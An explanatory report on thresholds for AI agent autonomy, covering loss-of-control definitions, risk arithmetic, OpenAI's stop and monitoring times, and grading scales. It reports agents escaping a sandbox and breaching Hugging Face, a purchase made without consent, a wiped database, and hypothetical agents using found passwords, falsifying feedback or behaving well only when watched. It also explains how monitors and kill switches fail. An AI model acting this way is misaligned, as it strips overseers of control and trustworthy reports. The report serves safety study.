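# Autonomy thresholds for AI agents: duration, scope and consequences of autonomous operation, and the risk of losing control

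## What autonomy, loss of control and a threshold mean

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling outside software services or sending messages to other agents. It gathers information, acts and checks the result in a loop until the task ends or something interrupts it, whereas a chatbot answers a question and then waits. Every agent has a model, which works out the next step, and a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes the harness as the part that controls which actions the agent can take, so it is a natural place to put a limit.

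Some agents now run for hours without a person approving each step. This saves labour, but a mistake or unwanted action can continue for some time before anybody notices it. Researchers, companies and governments have therefore looked for thresholds, meaning points fixed in advance beyond which an agent may be given more independence only with more safeguards, or not at all. One could try to measure at least three aspects of an agent's independence: how long it runs unattended, how much it can access, and how serious and reversible its actions are.

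Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent by its tools. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, defines an agent as a system that can plan and "autonomously act towards achieving goals" with its tools, which makes autonomy part of being an agent. Anthropic's definition is more useful for thresholds because it lets the degree of autonomy vary. Under it, a system that asks permission before every action is still an agent, with very little autonomy.

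### Capability, permission and use

Take a coding agent that maintains the website of a small online shop. A developer asks it to find out why some payments fail and fix the problem. The agent can read and edit the shop's code and run tests on it.

The agent's capability is what it can do when tested, whether or not it is allowed to do so in use. Suppose tests show that it can handle such a repair alone, from diagnosis to publishing the new code on the live site. Its granted autonomy is what it may do without a person's approval. The developer might let it edit and test freely but require approval for any release. Its exercised autonomy is what it then does without human involvement. This can be less than it was granted, for instance if the agent stops after ten minutes to ask which of two repairs the developer prefers. It can also be more. If the agent finds a password in a settings file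 and uses it to publish the repair without approval, it has taken an unsanctioned action, meaning one its operators did not authorise, even if the repair works.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a mediocre one can have high autonomy if it runs unattended on a simple, well-defined job. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Agency grows with the tools an agent has. An agent that can only operate a calculator, but does so all day in the background, has high autonomy and low agency.

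Most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), although a benchmark score doesn't measure how often the agent will involve its user. An agent's capability and its autonomy in practice can differ widely. Anthropic compared an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, with its own usage records from around the start of 2026. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours about half the time. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, only about one in a thousand stretches of work ran longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic notes that the two figures are not directly comparable, because METR's measures the difficulty of a task in human working time and its own measures elapsed time. It still takes them together as a sign that people allow models less autonomy than the models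 could handle.

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as set mainly by the developer, and define it as the extent to which an agent "is designed to operate without user involvement". Anthropic describes autonomy as emerging from a deployment, meaning a particular model in a particular product used by a particular person. Claude Code, for example, asks for approval of each action by default, but the user can switch approvals off, with or without watching closely, and the model may stop to ask a question when it could have carried on. The two accounts can be partly reconciled, because the design fixes much of what an agent may do and the deployment determines what it does. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) also treats autonomy as partly dependent on the deployment context, and as continuous, with several dimensions.

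The same model can therefore need different limits in two companies. A test before release cannot show that the shop's developer has switched off approvals and left the agent unattended. Several researchers have proposed scales for grading autonomy, mostly by the user's role, and these grades also describe a deployment rather than a model.

### Duration, scope and consequentiality

Duration is how long an agent operates between points at which a person can check and redirect it. If the shop's developer sits at the screen with a working stop button, the duration is very short, even if the agent works for an hour without interruption. If the agent starts at ten in the evening and nobody looks until six, the duration is eight hours. Anthropic measures the time from when Claude starts working to when it finishes, asks something or gets interrupted. This is easier to record but does not distinguish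 between the two cases. The amount an agent does in an hour also varies. For example, Anthropic offers a mode for one of its models that produces output two and a half times faster.

Scope covers the systems, data, tools, money and other agents that an agent can reach or affect. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines a close equivalent, the "action space", as the agent's tools, its permissions and the systems it can communicate with. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish reach from permission in their work for Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models deceive their evaluators or pursue goals of their own. They call the opportunities that an environment offers "affordances", and the authorisations to use them "permissions". In the shop, the password in the settings file is an affordance that nobody gave the agent permission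 to use, so a list of the agent's permissions would understate its scope.

Consequentiality is how much harm an agent's actions can do and how hard that harm is to undo. Editing a test copy of the website ranks low, since the developer can restore the old version in seconds. Publishing a faulty repair is worse because, although the developer can withdraw it, some customers may already have paid the wrong amount. Deleting the customer database could end the business, unless there is a recent backup, in which case restoring it takes an afternoon. Consequentiality depends on the surroundings as much as on the action. The consequences can also outlast the agent's run. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system, which may remain in force after the agent is stopped.

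None of these quantities is a substitute for the others. The calculator agent runs for weeks without access to anything important, while a single command can delete a database in less than a second.

### Loss of control

People use "loss of control" for events ranging from an unwanted purchase to human extinction. Stix and colleagues reviewed the definitions in use and found no consensus. Some writers require an AI more intelligent than humans, others only a sufficiently capable machine, and they disagree on whether people can ever regain control. Stix and colleagues also looked at older safety-critical industries, with little success. In aviation the phrase can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path, and in the nuclear industry that somebody has lost radioactive material.

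They drew 40 scenarios of loss of control from 130 works and kept the 12 that had enough detail to estimate the economic cost of the outcome. They graded these by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how difficult it is to interrupt the harm). Persistence has two components because interrupting the harm may require stopping both the AI system and a process it has already started. The result is a taxonomy with three degrees of loss of control.

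- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. The authors give two real cases. A coding agent wiped a company's production database despite an instruction to change nothing, and OpenAI's Operator bought a product when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here. In one, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and recovery comes slowly after people pull systems offline.
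- *Strict loss of control* is maximally severe and permanent. The other four scenarios belong here, and all four end in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues draw the line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control at an economic loss of about $1.4 billion. They based this on a threshold from 2011, when the US Department of Homeland Security, with the intelligence community and others, defined which events count as national in scale. For a cyberattack on data, the threshold was a loss of $1 billion, which Stix and colleagues adjusted for inflation.

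Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the work, calls the taxonomy approximate rather than numerically sharp, and there are reasons to treat the threshold as approximate too. The least costly of the 12 scenarios comes to about $30 billion, some twenty times the threshold, so no scenario lies near it. The same US assessment set a mark of only $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, but the taxonomy uses the highest figure available. The main difficulty for this report is that the taxonomy uses one estimate of economic cost for both severity and persistence, on the grounds that this is close enough for the scenarios plotted. That leaves no place for an agent that nobody can stop but that does little damage, which is the kind of agent one would want to notice early. The work does acknowledge that some Deviations may be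 warning signs of worse.

Stix and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for the Bounded and Strict degrees, but others use it more freely. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell applying it to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By the economic test, that breach would have to cost more than $1.4 billion to rise above Deviation. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which announced the Panel's brief on the same incident, sets no minimum level of harm. It defines loss of control as a situation in which humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or ..." an autonomous AI system.

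RAND, a nonprofit research institution, published a definition that lies between these. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as situations where human oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. It requires both a failure of oversight and bad results, which suits emergency planners, who care about disasters and not about every stray purchase. But "adequately" and "potentially" leave much to judgement, and an engineer watching the shop's agent could not tell from this wording when control had been lost.

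*How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, a Eurasia Review opinion article about military systems, defines loss of control as the point at which accountable people can no longer prevent, interrupt or contain an AI system's consequential actions outside its authority within the time the mission requires. This definition doesn't require proof that the system intended to defy anyone. In the article's example, an operator withdraws a logistics system's authority to redirect shipments. The main screen confirms the order, but a second agent keeps issuing changes through another service until it is too late to cancel them.

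The test is whether people can detect the problem, decide what to do, intervene and confirm that the intervention worked before the harm becomes unacceptable. Suppose the shop's agent starts an unsanctioned operation that will overwrite the payment records in ten minutes. An alert reaches the developer after four minutes, she needs five to understand it, and cutting off the agent's access takes two more. The intervention time, from the first unsanctioned action to the moment the agent stops, is eleven minutes. That is one minute too late, so control has failed. With a good backup, eleven minutes would have been soon enough. The Eurasia Review article therefore argues against any single number of seconds and for a response time tied to the hazards of each deployment.

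The military definition of loss of control can be generalised to a state in which the people responsible for an AI system can no longer prevent, stop or contain its harmful actions in time. This definition is the most useful for discussing thresholds because people can rehearse stopping the system and time how long it takes. Its weakness is that someone must specify beforehand which harms are unacceptable and how soon they would occur. The economic grading is still useful for judging how bad a failure was or could be.

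### The parts and uses of a threshold

A threshold is a stated level of a measured quantity, the indicator, at which a stated response becomes due. Many things called thresholds lack an indicator, a level or a response. Apollo's $1.4 billion line has an indicator and a level but triggers no response, and nobody could measure the indicator until the damage was done. In September 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted a call for an institution that could convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. That proposal has a response but no level yet. Somani and colleagues found a similar gap in emergency planning, where no clear threshold determines when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

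Thresholds for agents have three main uses. On the shop's coding agent they might look like this, with invented levels:

| Use | Indicator | Level | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability level that triggers safeguards | Length of coding task the model completes half the time in tests | One working day | The model's developer adds monitoring before release |
| Limit on permissions | Type of action the agent attempts | Any change to the live payment records | The harness blocks the action until a person approves it |
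| Alarm that triggers a pause | Attempts to use a password from outside the task | One attempt | The harness withdraws all access and an engineer investigates |

The capability level can be applied before anyone deploys the model, which gives time to prepare. Leading developers already restrict the release of models that exceed risk thresholds they set themselves, as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI noted in July 2026, and some of these thresholds now appear in law. Because the level measures only capability, it applies equally to a model that requests approval before every step and to the same model running overnight with approvals turned off.

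A limit on permissions applies to the deployment and can directly restrict duration, scope or consequentiality. For example, it can require a check at least every hour, deny access to customer data, or require approval for payments. Stix and colleagues recommend the security principle of least privilege, under which a system gets only the permissions its task requires. How reliable a limit is depends largely on what enforces it. OpenAI had trained Operator to ask for consent before irreversible actions such as purchases, but it still made a purchase without asking. Training gave the model only a tendency to ask, whereas a payment account that rejects any order without the user's confirmation is a barrier outside the model. Where events move faster than people can react, only an external barrier set in advance can enforce the limit.

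An alarm operates while the agent runs, so it depends on detection. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has fallen behind AI capabilities, and that people cannot contain what they cannot see. The pause has to work as well. Homeland Security Newswire describes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop and then checks that they have lost access and are doing nothing, including when they work as a team. Gulf News cites advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that ending an agent's processes may not be enough, so an emergency control may need to cut network access and agents' links to the infrastructure that runs their models.

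The hardest setting to choose is what an alarm should do when records are missing or unreliable. An article in Eurasia Review argues that, in consequential work, missing evidence is reason enough to reduce the agent's permissions until someone can check, because control is unverified even if nothing shows that it has failed. An organisation may be tempted to carry on instead because it has no proof of danger.

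## Why longer, wider and more consequential operation could weaken oversight

The theoretical case for limiting autonomy has a separate argument for each dimension. An agent that runs for longer has more opportunities to do something unsanctioned before anyone checks. With wider scope, a single such action can have more widespread effects. If the action is also hard to undo, an overseer who notices it late may be able to do little more than prevent the next one. Simple arithmetic makes the case more precise, although the results depend heavily on quantities that are hard to measure.

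### Duration and the chance of an unsanctioned action

Suppose that an agent takes serious unsanctioned actions at random, at a constant average rate of λ (the Greek letter lambda) per hour. To find the chance that it gets through T hours without one, divide the run into n short intervals. The chance of an event in any one interval is about λT/n, so the chance of none in the whole run is about (1 − λT/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches exp(−λT), where exp is the exponential function. The chance of at least one serious unsanctioned action is therefore:

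1 − exp(−λT)

If λ = 0.001, an invented value that means one event per thousand hours on average, the chance of at least one event is 0.8% in an eight-hour night, 15.5% in a week of continuous running and 51% in thirty days. Over short runs, doubling the duration almost doubles the risk.

The formula also gives a time limit: at this rate, an agent would have to stop after about ten hours to keep the chance below 1%. An agent with a tenth of the rate could run for about a hundred hours at the same risk, and one with ten times the rate for only about one hour. A limit in hours therefore means little without an estimate of λ for that agent on that kind of work.

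Checking on the agent every eight hours shortens the time a problem goes unnoticed, but it does not change the total chance of an unsanctioned action during the week. A week contains 21 eight-hour shifts, and 21 chances of 0.8% combine to the same 15.5%. An unsanctioned action is about equally likely at any point between two checks, so on average it goes unnoticed for roughly half the interval, which is four hours with a check every eight hours and three and a half days with a weekly check.

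Checks also get harder as the interval between them grows. An agent that acts once every five seconds takes 5,760 actions in an eight-hour night. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each would need sixteen hours, twice as long as the agent took. In practice the reviewer has to look at a sample or read a summary, and the agent may have written the summary.

### What scope and consequentiality add

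The formula doesn't account for how far a serious event reaches, so a serious mistake in a test copy of the online shop's website counts the same as one on the live site. Scope can also change which safeguards are available. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company relies on different protections as a model moves from research to use by employees and then by the public. During research, OpenAI depends heavily on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are isolated environments that restrict what a model can reach. The model leaves the sandbox when employees start to use it for practical work. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says that the model can then reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure, and that OpenAI regards this as a large change in risk. The company then has to rely more on monitoring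 and on alignment, meaning the model's tendency to behave as its developers intend. Monitoring helps only if a person or an automatic mechanism acts on what it finds, whereas a sandbox without flaws restricts the model even when nobody is paying attention.

Consequentiality determines whether a late intervention still helps. If the shop's agent has been sending refunds to the wrong customers, each minute of delay may cost money that the shop will never recover. A rough count of the actions that nobody can take back is:

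irreversible actions before the stop = actions per hour × intervention time in hours × irreversible share

Suppose an agent takes 720 actions an hour and 0.8% of them are irreversible, the share in Anthropic's usage data. If stopping the agent takes an hour, it will take about 5.8 irreversible actions in that time. If stopping it takes 35 seconds, it will take seven actions, of which 0.06 on average will be irreversible, so only about one stop in eighteen would come after an irreversible action.

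Most irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, do little harm. The 0.8% also describes ordinary work. An agent that has exceeded its authority may be doing something quite different, such as deleting records or copying data to an outside server, and the share of irreversible actions in those runs could be far higher.

A more general objection to formulas of this kind comes from Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), who warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that multiplying capability, autonomy, access and other factors into one universal measure of risk would hide important differences between the ways harm can arise. They prefer to compare what AI systems can do with people's capacity to understand, constrain and interrupt them, and call the difference the capability–control gap. They accept that neither side of this comparison has an agreed unit, so the gap gives no safety threshold.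 The intervention-time formula avoids this problem because its terms are a count, a time and a share, all of which an organisation could measure. But it yields only a number of actions, so someone still has to judge how bad those actions would be.

### OpenAI's alert, triage and stop times

OpenAI has published figures for parts of its intervention time. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company described new safeguards in an August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. In November it added Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports the August figures, and Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026) reports the November figure.

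| Interval | Starts when | Ends when | Stated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | The monitoring system surfaces a concern | It issues an alert | 30 minutes (a target) |
| Triage | Staff receive an alert about a likely violation of a critical security boundary | They establish that it is a false alarm, or pause the activity | 30 minutes (an expectation) |
| Stop | Control Room receives an instruction to stop a job | The model can produce no more output for that job | 35 seconds (a maximum) |

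If the three intervals follow one another and each takes the full time, they add up to just over an hour. At the rates in the illustrative example, that allows about 5.8 irreversible actions. The 35-second interval is only 1% of the total. OpenAI says it wants to reduce that interval to zero, but this would hardly change the result unless alerts and decisions also became much faster.

Reports differ on when the 30 minutes in OpenAI's alert target begin. Help Net Security counts from the moment a concern surfaces, whereas *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) counts from the concerning activity itself. If the count starts only when a concern surfaces, an agent could act for hours beforehand and OpenAI would still meet its target.

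The stop interval measures only how long it takes to stop the model, which is narrower than the phrase "kill switch" suggests. Each research job has an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. Once someone cancels the job, the software stops generating anything for it. The delay arises because the software stores recent permissions briefly to cope with the volume of requests. This design works even if researchers have not written a working stop function into their experiment, and if Control Room itself fails, the software blocks all requests. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the rest of the research process may keep running without the model. For example, a script the agent has already started could presumably carry on deleting files. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not released independent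 test results or figures on how often false alerts have led to a stop.

These times also apply to different activities. In August, the alert and triage times applied to reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for its results) and to evaluations, when either involved tools and models at least as capable as one called Sol. They also applied to all tool use by the newer Astra model. The 35 seconds apply to research jobs. OpenAI has separate systems that can take down deployments of models the public uses, so the table doesn't show how quickly anyone could stop an agent at a customer's company.

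A case from 20 September, before Control Room, shows how far practice can fall short of a target. An agent in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began to investigate three minutes later, both well inside the August times. Yet the run continued for about two and a half hours, mostly after the person had started investigating. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the run had not stopped automatically as expected, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped". At 720 actions an hour, an agent could take 1,800 actions in that time, about 14 of which would be irreversible. OpenAI now stops a job automatically if monitoring shows that a model in training has reached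 the internet, so a person no longer has to make the decision in that case.

An hour may still be soon enough if the harm takes longer to occur. OpenAI replayed the July incident with its improved monitoring. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the alert would have come about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. With that warning, even the slow response of September would probably have been in time. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because OpenAI ran the test itself, on an incident whose details it already knew. The same alert would also come too late to stop an agent that escapes and does its damage within ten minutes.

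### When the simple model is wrong

There is no strong reason to expect λ to be constant. If it changes during a run, one has to add up the hourly rates instead of multiplying λ by T. If λ is 0.001 on the first day and then doubles each day, the chance of at least one event in a week is 95%, compared with 15.5% if it stays constant. If λ halves each day, the chance is less than 5%. A one-day test could not distinguish between these agents, because they all have the same rate on the first day.

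The rate at which an agent oversteps might rise over time because an early misunderstanding carries through the later work, or because the agent collects passwords and permissions as it goes. It might fall if the dangerous steps, such as setting up access to a server, come at the beginning. It might also have little to do with time. If agents overstep mainly when something blocks their task, a short job with five obstacles is riskier than a long one with none, and a limit in hours doesn't address the main cause of the risk.

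More troublingly, λ may depend on the oversight itself. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which an AI system behaves well during evaluation and pursues other objectives when it is less likely to be caught, but does not estimate how likely this is. For such an agent, the rate measured under observation could be close to zero and useless for predicting its behavior when left unattended overnight.

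Fast agents pose a simpler problem because they take more actions in the same time. At 720 actions an hour, a λ of 0.001 per hour means one serious event per 720,000 actions. If the risk comes with each action, an agent that works two and a half times as fast (the speed-up that Anthropic offers for one of its models) does twenty hours' worth of actions in an eight-hour shift. Its chance of a serious event in that shift is then about 2% rather than 0.8%, and it also takes more irreversible actions before anyone can stop it. A limit on the number of actions would account for speed, but a single action can still be a command that deletes a thousand files.

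Running several agents at once also increases the exposure. For N independent agents, the formula becomes 1 − exp(−NλT), so a hundred agents with a λ of 0.001 per hour have a 55% chance of at least one serious event in eight hours. 日本時事新聞 mentions that OpenAI used 10,000 agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. At the same invented rate, that many agents would average ten serious events an hour.

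But agents in a group are rarely independent. They may run the same model, follow the same flawed instruction or pass messages to one another, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did. In the extreme case, either all hundred agents fail together or none does. The chance of any failure in eight hours then drops back to 0.8%, and the average number of failures stays the same, but when a failure happens, all hundred agents have to be stopped at once. That would overwhelm an operations team that can comfortably investigate one alert every half hour, even though its records until then would look better than those of a team with independent agents.

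### How feedback to the overseer fails

The intervention time includes the time it takes to notice that something is wrong, which depends on the information that reaches the overseer. Barrett and colleagues analyse this with STAMP, a safety engineering method that treats accidents as failures of control and not only as the result of broken parts. An analyst first names the losses to avoid and then draws the system as a loop of control and feedback. Next, the analyst looks for cases where it would be unsafe to give an unneeded command, withhold a needed one, give one at the wrong time or keep one in force for too long or too short a time. Finally, the analyst works out what could cause each case.

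In the shop example, the developer is the controller, and the agent and the website together are the process she controls. She acts on them through permissions and a stop button, and observes them through logs and alerts. Her decisions depend on her process model, which is her understanding of what the agent is doing and what it can do.

Feedback can be missing, wrong or late. It is missing if the agent works through a service that nobody logs, and wrong if the agent reports that it finished a repair when it only hid the error messages. Barrett and colleagues also consider an AI system that manipulates the feedback to avoid oversight, and one that tampers with command authentication so that it can treat the real controller as an impostor. Both actions become easier as scope widens, because the agent may then be able to reach the logs or the stop mechanism. Late feedback is most harmful when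 the agent is much faster than the overseer, who then has to predict what the agent will do instead of reacting to it. Barrett and colleagues doubt that people can predict a fast, complex system well.

Even accurate feedback may not help an overseer whose understanding of the agent is out of date. One of their scenarios is a controller who underestimates an AI system and protects against a weaker one. Constantin reports a similar case at OpenAI, where monitoring was not running on the model that escaped in July because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

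An overseer may also understand the problem and still not act. Barrett and colleagues describe organisations that have come to depend on an AI system and will not switch it off because of the cost. A shop whose agent handles every refund cannot easily pause it during a sale. The confusion at OpenAI in September had a different cause, but there too the command came late even though the alert was prompt.

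Barrett and colleagues note that people may also relax safeguards after a period without accidents, even though they may simply have been lucky. With λ at 0.001 in the formula, almost four in five organisations that ran an agent for eight hours every night would go a month without a serious event. Many of them might reasonably conclude that nightly checks were unnecessary and switch to weekly ones, even though the agent had become no more reliable.

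This analysis identifies ways oversight can fail but not how often they occur. Barrett and colleagues tried their framework on a hypothetical case, an agent that monitors chat messages for an intelligence agency, and they do not claim it will find every hazard. The framework covers only a simple loop in which people control one process that includes an AI system. It leaves out overseers who use AI to help them and interactions between agents. It therefore fits the shop better than it fits OpenAI, where automated investigators examine potential concerns before any person sees them.

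### Whether ordinary supervision is enough

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell et al., 2025) argues that the more control people give up, the greater the risks to them. The arithmetic supports the direction of this claim. At any constant rate λ above zero, an agent that runs indefinitely will eventually do something serious, and if nobody is in a position to intervene, the intervention time has no upper limit.

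The journalist Timothy Lee thinks the problem is much more manageable. In *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, published in Understanding AI, he argues that people have always delegated work to others whose interests may differ from their own, and that the usual ways of supervising them will mostly work for agents too. He accepts that approving each step is a poor method. When he tried Claude Code, he often did not understand the commands it wanted to run, and he soon gave it blanket permission for many of them. He thinks a company can do better by putting the agent in a sandbox with only the files it needs, waiting for the result and throwing it away if it is bad. These limits can be stricter than any an employer could impose on a person, because an employee needs access for many different tasks, while a company can create a fresh copy of the agent for each one.

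Lee would put the main human check at the point where the work leaves the sandbox. Software companies already keep earlier versions of their code so they can reverse changes. They also run automatic tests, ask an experienced developer to review each change and often release it to a small share of users first. Lee's method allows a long duration by keeping scope narrow and making most actions reversible, since duration matters little when an agent can affect nothing outside its sandbox.

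Mitchell and colleagues could reply that sandboxing works only if the sandbox holds. OpenAI's agents got out of one in July, and the company now cites that incident as the reason not to rely on sandboxing alone. It has added virtual machines, cut its research clusters off from the internet and assigned teams of its strongest models to look for ways out. Few companies that use agents could afford similar precautions. Many useful jobs also require live access. An agent that answers customers or manages a network can't work in isolation and hand over the results later.

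Lee could answer that OpenAI's experience supports him. He expects organisations to learn by trial and error, and does not claim that agents will never cause harm. After one barrier failed, the company added more layers of familiar security measures. The stop times also show that people can build effective controls for agents once they decide to. Mitchell and colleagues oppose full autonomy, but a sandboxed agent whose work a developer reviews before release is not fully autonomous, so the two positions may be compatible for much everyday work.

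They disagree more about the effects of competition. In a 2024 paper, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others argued that companies, governments and militaries might have to cut back on expensive human checks or lose to rivals that had done so. Lee calls this a failure of imagination, arguing that good supervision lets an organisation keep most of the benefits. However, OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, and Help Net Security reports that the stricter security requirements have delayed research. OpenAI accepted the extra computing and the delays, but only after a breach, so its example gives some support to each side.

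Trial and error is the part of Lee's case that depends most on how serious the consequences of failure are. It works well when a failed attempt wastes an afternoon and teaches the company something, but it is a poor way to find out whether an agent can safely control a power grid. Lee partly allows for this, since he expects a hospital to test software for much longer than a video game company would. The hospital still has to know, however, which mistakes it must not make even once.

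The illustrative figures suggest that Lee's approach would come under strain as the number of agents grows. Only about six of an agent's 720 actions an hour are irreversible. If the harness could recognise those six and hold them for approval, one person could review one every ten minutes and let the rest through. This is close to what Lee recommends, and it would provide a lot of protection for little review time. But 10,000 agents working at the same rate would need 57,600 approvals an hour. No ordinary team could read that many, so other AI systems would have to do most of the reviewing. Organisations have little experience of supervising work in that way.

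## Scales for grading an agent's autonomy

An organisation that runs many agents cannot watch them all equally closely, so it needs a consistent way to decide which need the most attention. Researchers have proposed several scales for this purpose. Two invented agents at the online shop show how the scales work and where their grades differ.

The coding agent runs from ten at night until six in the morning in an isolated repository, a separate copy of the website's code and its history. It can change or delete any file there and run tests, but it has no internet access, no passwords and no way to publish anything. Nobody is available overnight, so it has to work around any obstacles. In the morning the developer reads the log and reviews the changes before using any of them.

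The shop's owner starts the payment agent on Monday mornings, and it works for five minutes. It compares new supplier invoices with the shop's orders and sends bank transfers of up to $20,000 in total. It asks the owner about any invoice without a matching order, but nobody reviews the other payments. The coding agent gets the higher grade on several of the scales, although most people would probably worry more about the payment agent.

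### The user's role

Feng and colleagues grade an agent by what its user still has to do. To keep everything else constant, they imagine one agent, with the same model, tools and computer throughout, that is always asked to help the user understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

- *L1, operator.* The user plans and carries out the research. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when asked.
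- *L2, collaborator.* The user and the agent agree on a plan and divide the work. The user can edit anything and take over at any time.
- *L3, consultant.* The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for expertise and preferences. The user can comment or pause it but may have no way to take over.
- *L4, approver.* The agent contacts the user only when it cannot get past an obstacle, such as a login page, or needs approval for a consequential action.
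- *L5, observer.* The agent makes every decision. The user can read its logs and press an emergency off-switch, but has no other influence.

The coding agent is at L5 and the payment agent, which asks about unmatched invoices, is at L4. Feng and colleagues would not necessarily object more to the coding agent, because they think L5 may be justified in a closed environment where an agent's actions cannot affect the outside world. Choosing safeguards therefore requires knowing the agent's environment as well as its level.

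The levels also describe how an agent is designed, and it may not behave that way. Feng and colleagues place OpenAI's Operator, the agent that bought a product without asking, at L2. At L4, a bored user may stop paying attention and approve everything, and Feng and colleagues ask how to detect a misaligned agent that takes advantage of this. Their definition of a user also includes other AI systems, so even at L1, where an "operator" directs the agent closely, there may be no person involved.

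Feng and colleagues propose that a third party, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, could issue *autonomy certificates*. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. To get one, the developer would submit the agent and an "autonomy case", an evidence-backed argument that the agent stays at or below that level, and the third party would run its own tests. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate. For example, if the shop gave the coding agent a password to the live website, the developer would have to apply again.

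The tests could be run as an *assisted evaluation*. The evaluator sets a pass mark and first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it passes, it is at L5. If not, a standby user offers the limited help typical of L4, such as approvals and rejections, and then becomes more involved in each further round until the agent passes. The agent's level is determined by the least involvement it needs to pass.

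This procedure measures how much help an agent needs, which can differ from how much it gets. A mediocre agent that its developer leaves running all night would fail the first round and receive a low autonomy level, even though nobody is involved in its actual work. The result makes more sense as a limit on how much autonomy the agent should have, so an agent that passes only when people approve its actions should have to ask for approval.

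### A profile with four dimensions

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives each agent a profile with separate grades for autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Its autonomy scale, adapted from the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for self-driving vehicles, runs from A.0, where the system can act only as its principal (the person or group directing it) dictates, to A.5, where it performs all tasks without oversight. At A.4, the system works alone in certain circumstances and under the principal's oversight in others. The payment agent fits A.4, while the coding agent is at A.5 overnight.

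Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider A.5 undesirable because the principal loses control. They make an exception for a system that is robustly aligned, has significantly limited capabilities and can affect only a wholly contained environment. The isolated repository may meet the last condition, but the developer can't infer anything about the agent's alignment from it.

*Efficacy* is an agent's ability to perceive and affect its environment. The grade depends on how much control the agent has there and on what kind of environment it is:

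| Environment | Agent only observes | Constrained control | Intermediate control | Comprehensive control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

A simulated environment has firm boundaries, and people can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people who act on its output. In a physical environment, it acts on objects directly, and the results may be irreversible.

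The isolated repository is closest to a simulated environment, and the coding agent can change everything in it, so the agent gets E.3. The payment agent is harder to place because no person stands between its decision and the transfer, yet it does not handle tangible objects. Its small set of actions makes it constrained, so it gets E.2 if the bank counts as a mediated environment and E.3 if it counts as a physical one. Many office agents would raise the same difficulty, because they work directly on email, databases and accounts. In either case, the payment agent, which can lose $20,000, ranks no higher than the coding agent, which can only spoil a copy of some files. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the matrix as a rough guide and suggest that adding speed, scale and reversibility could improve it. Adding reversibility would probably be enough to rank the payment agent above the coding agent.

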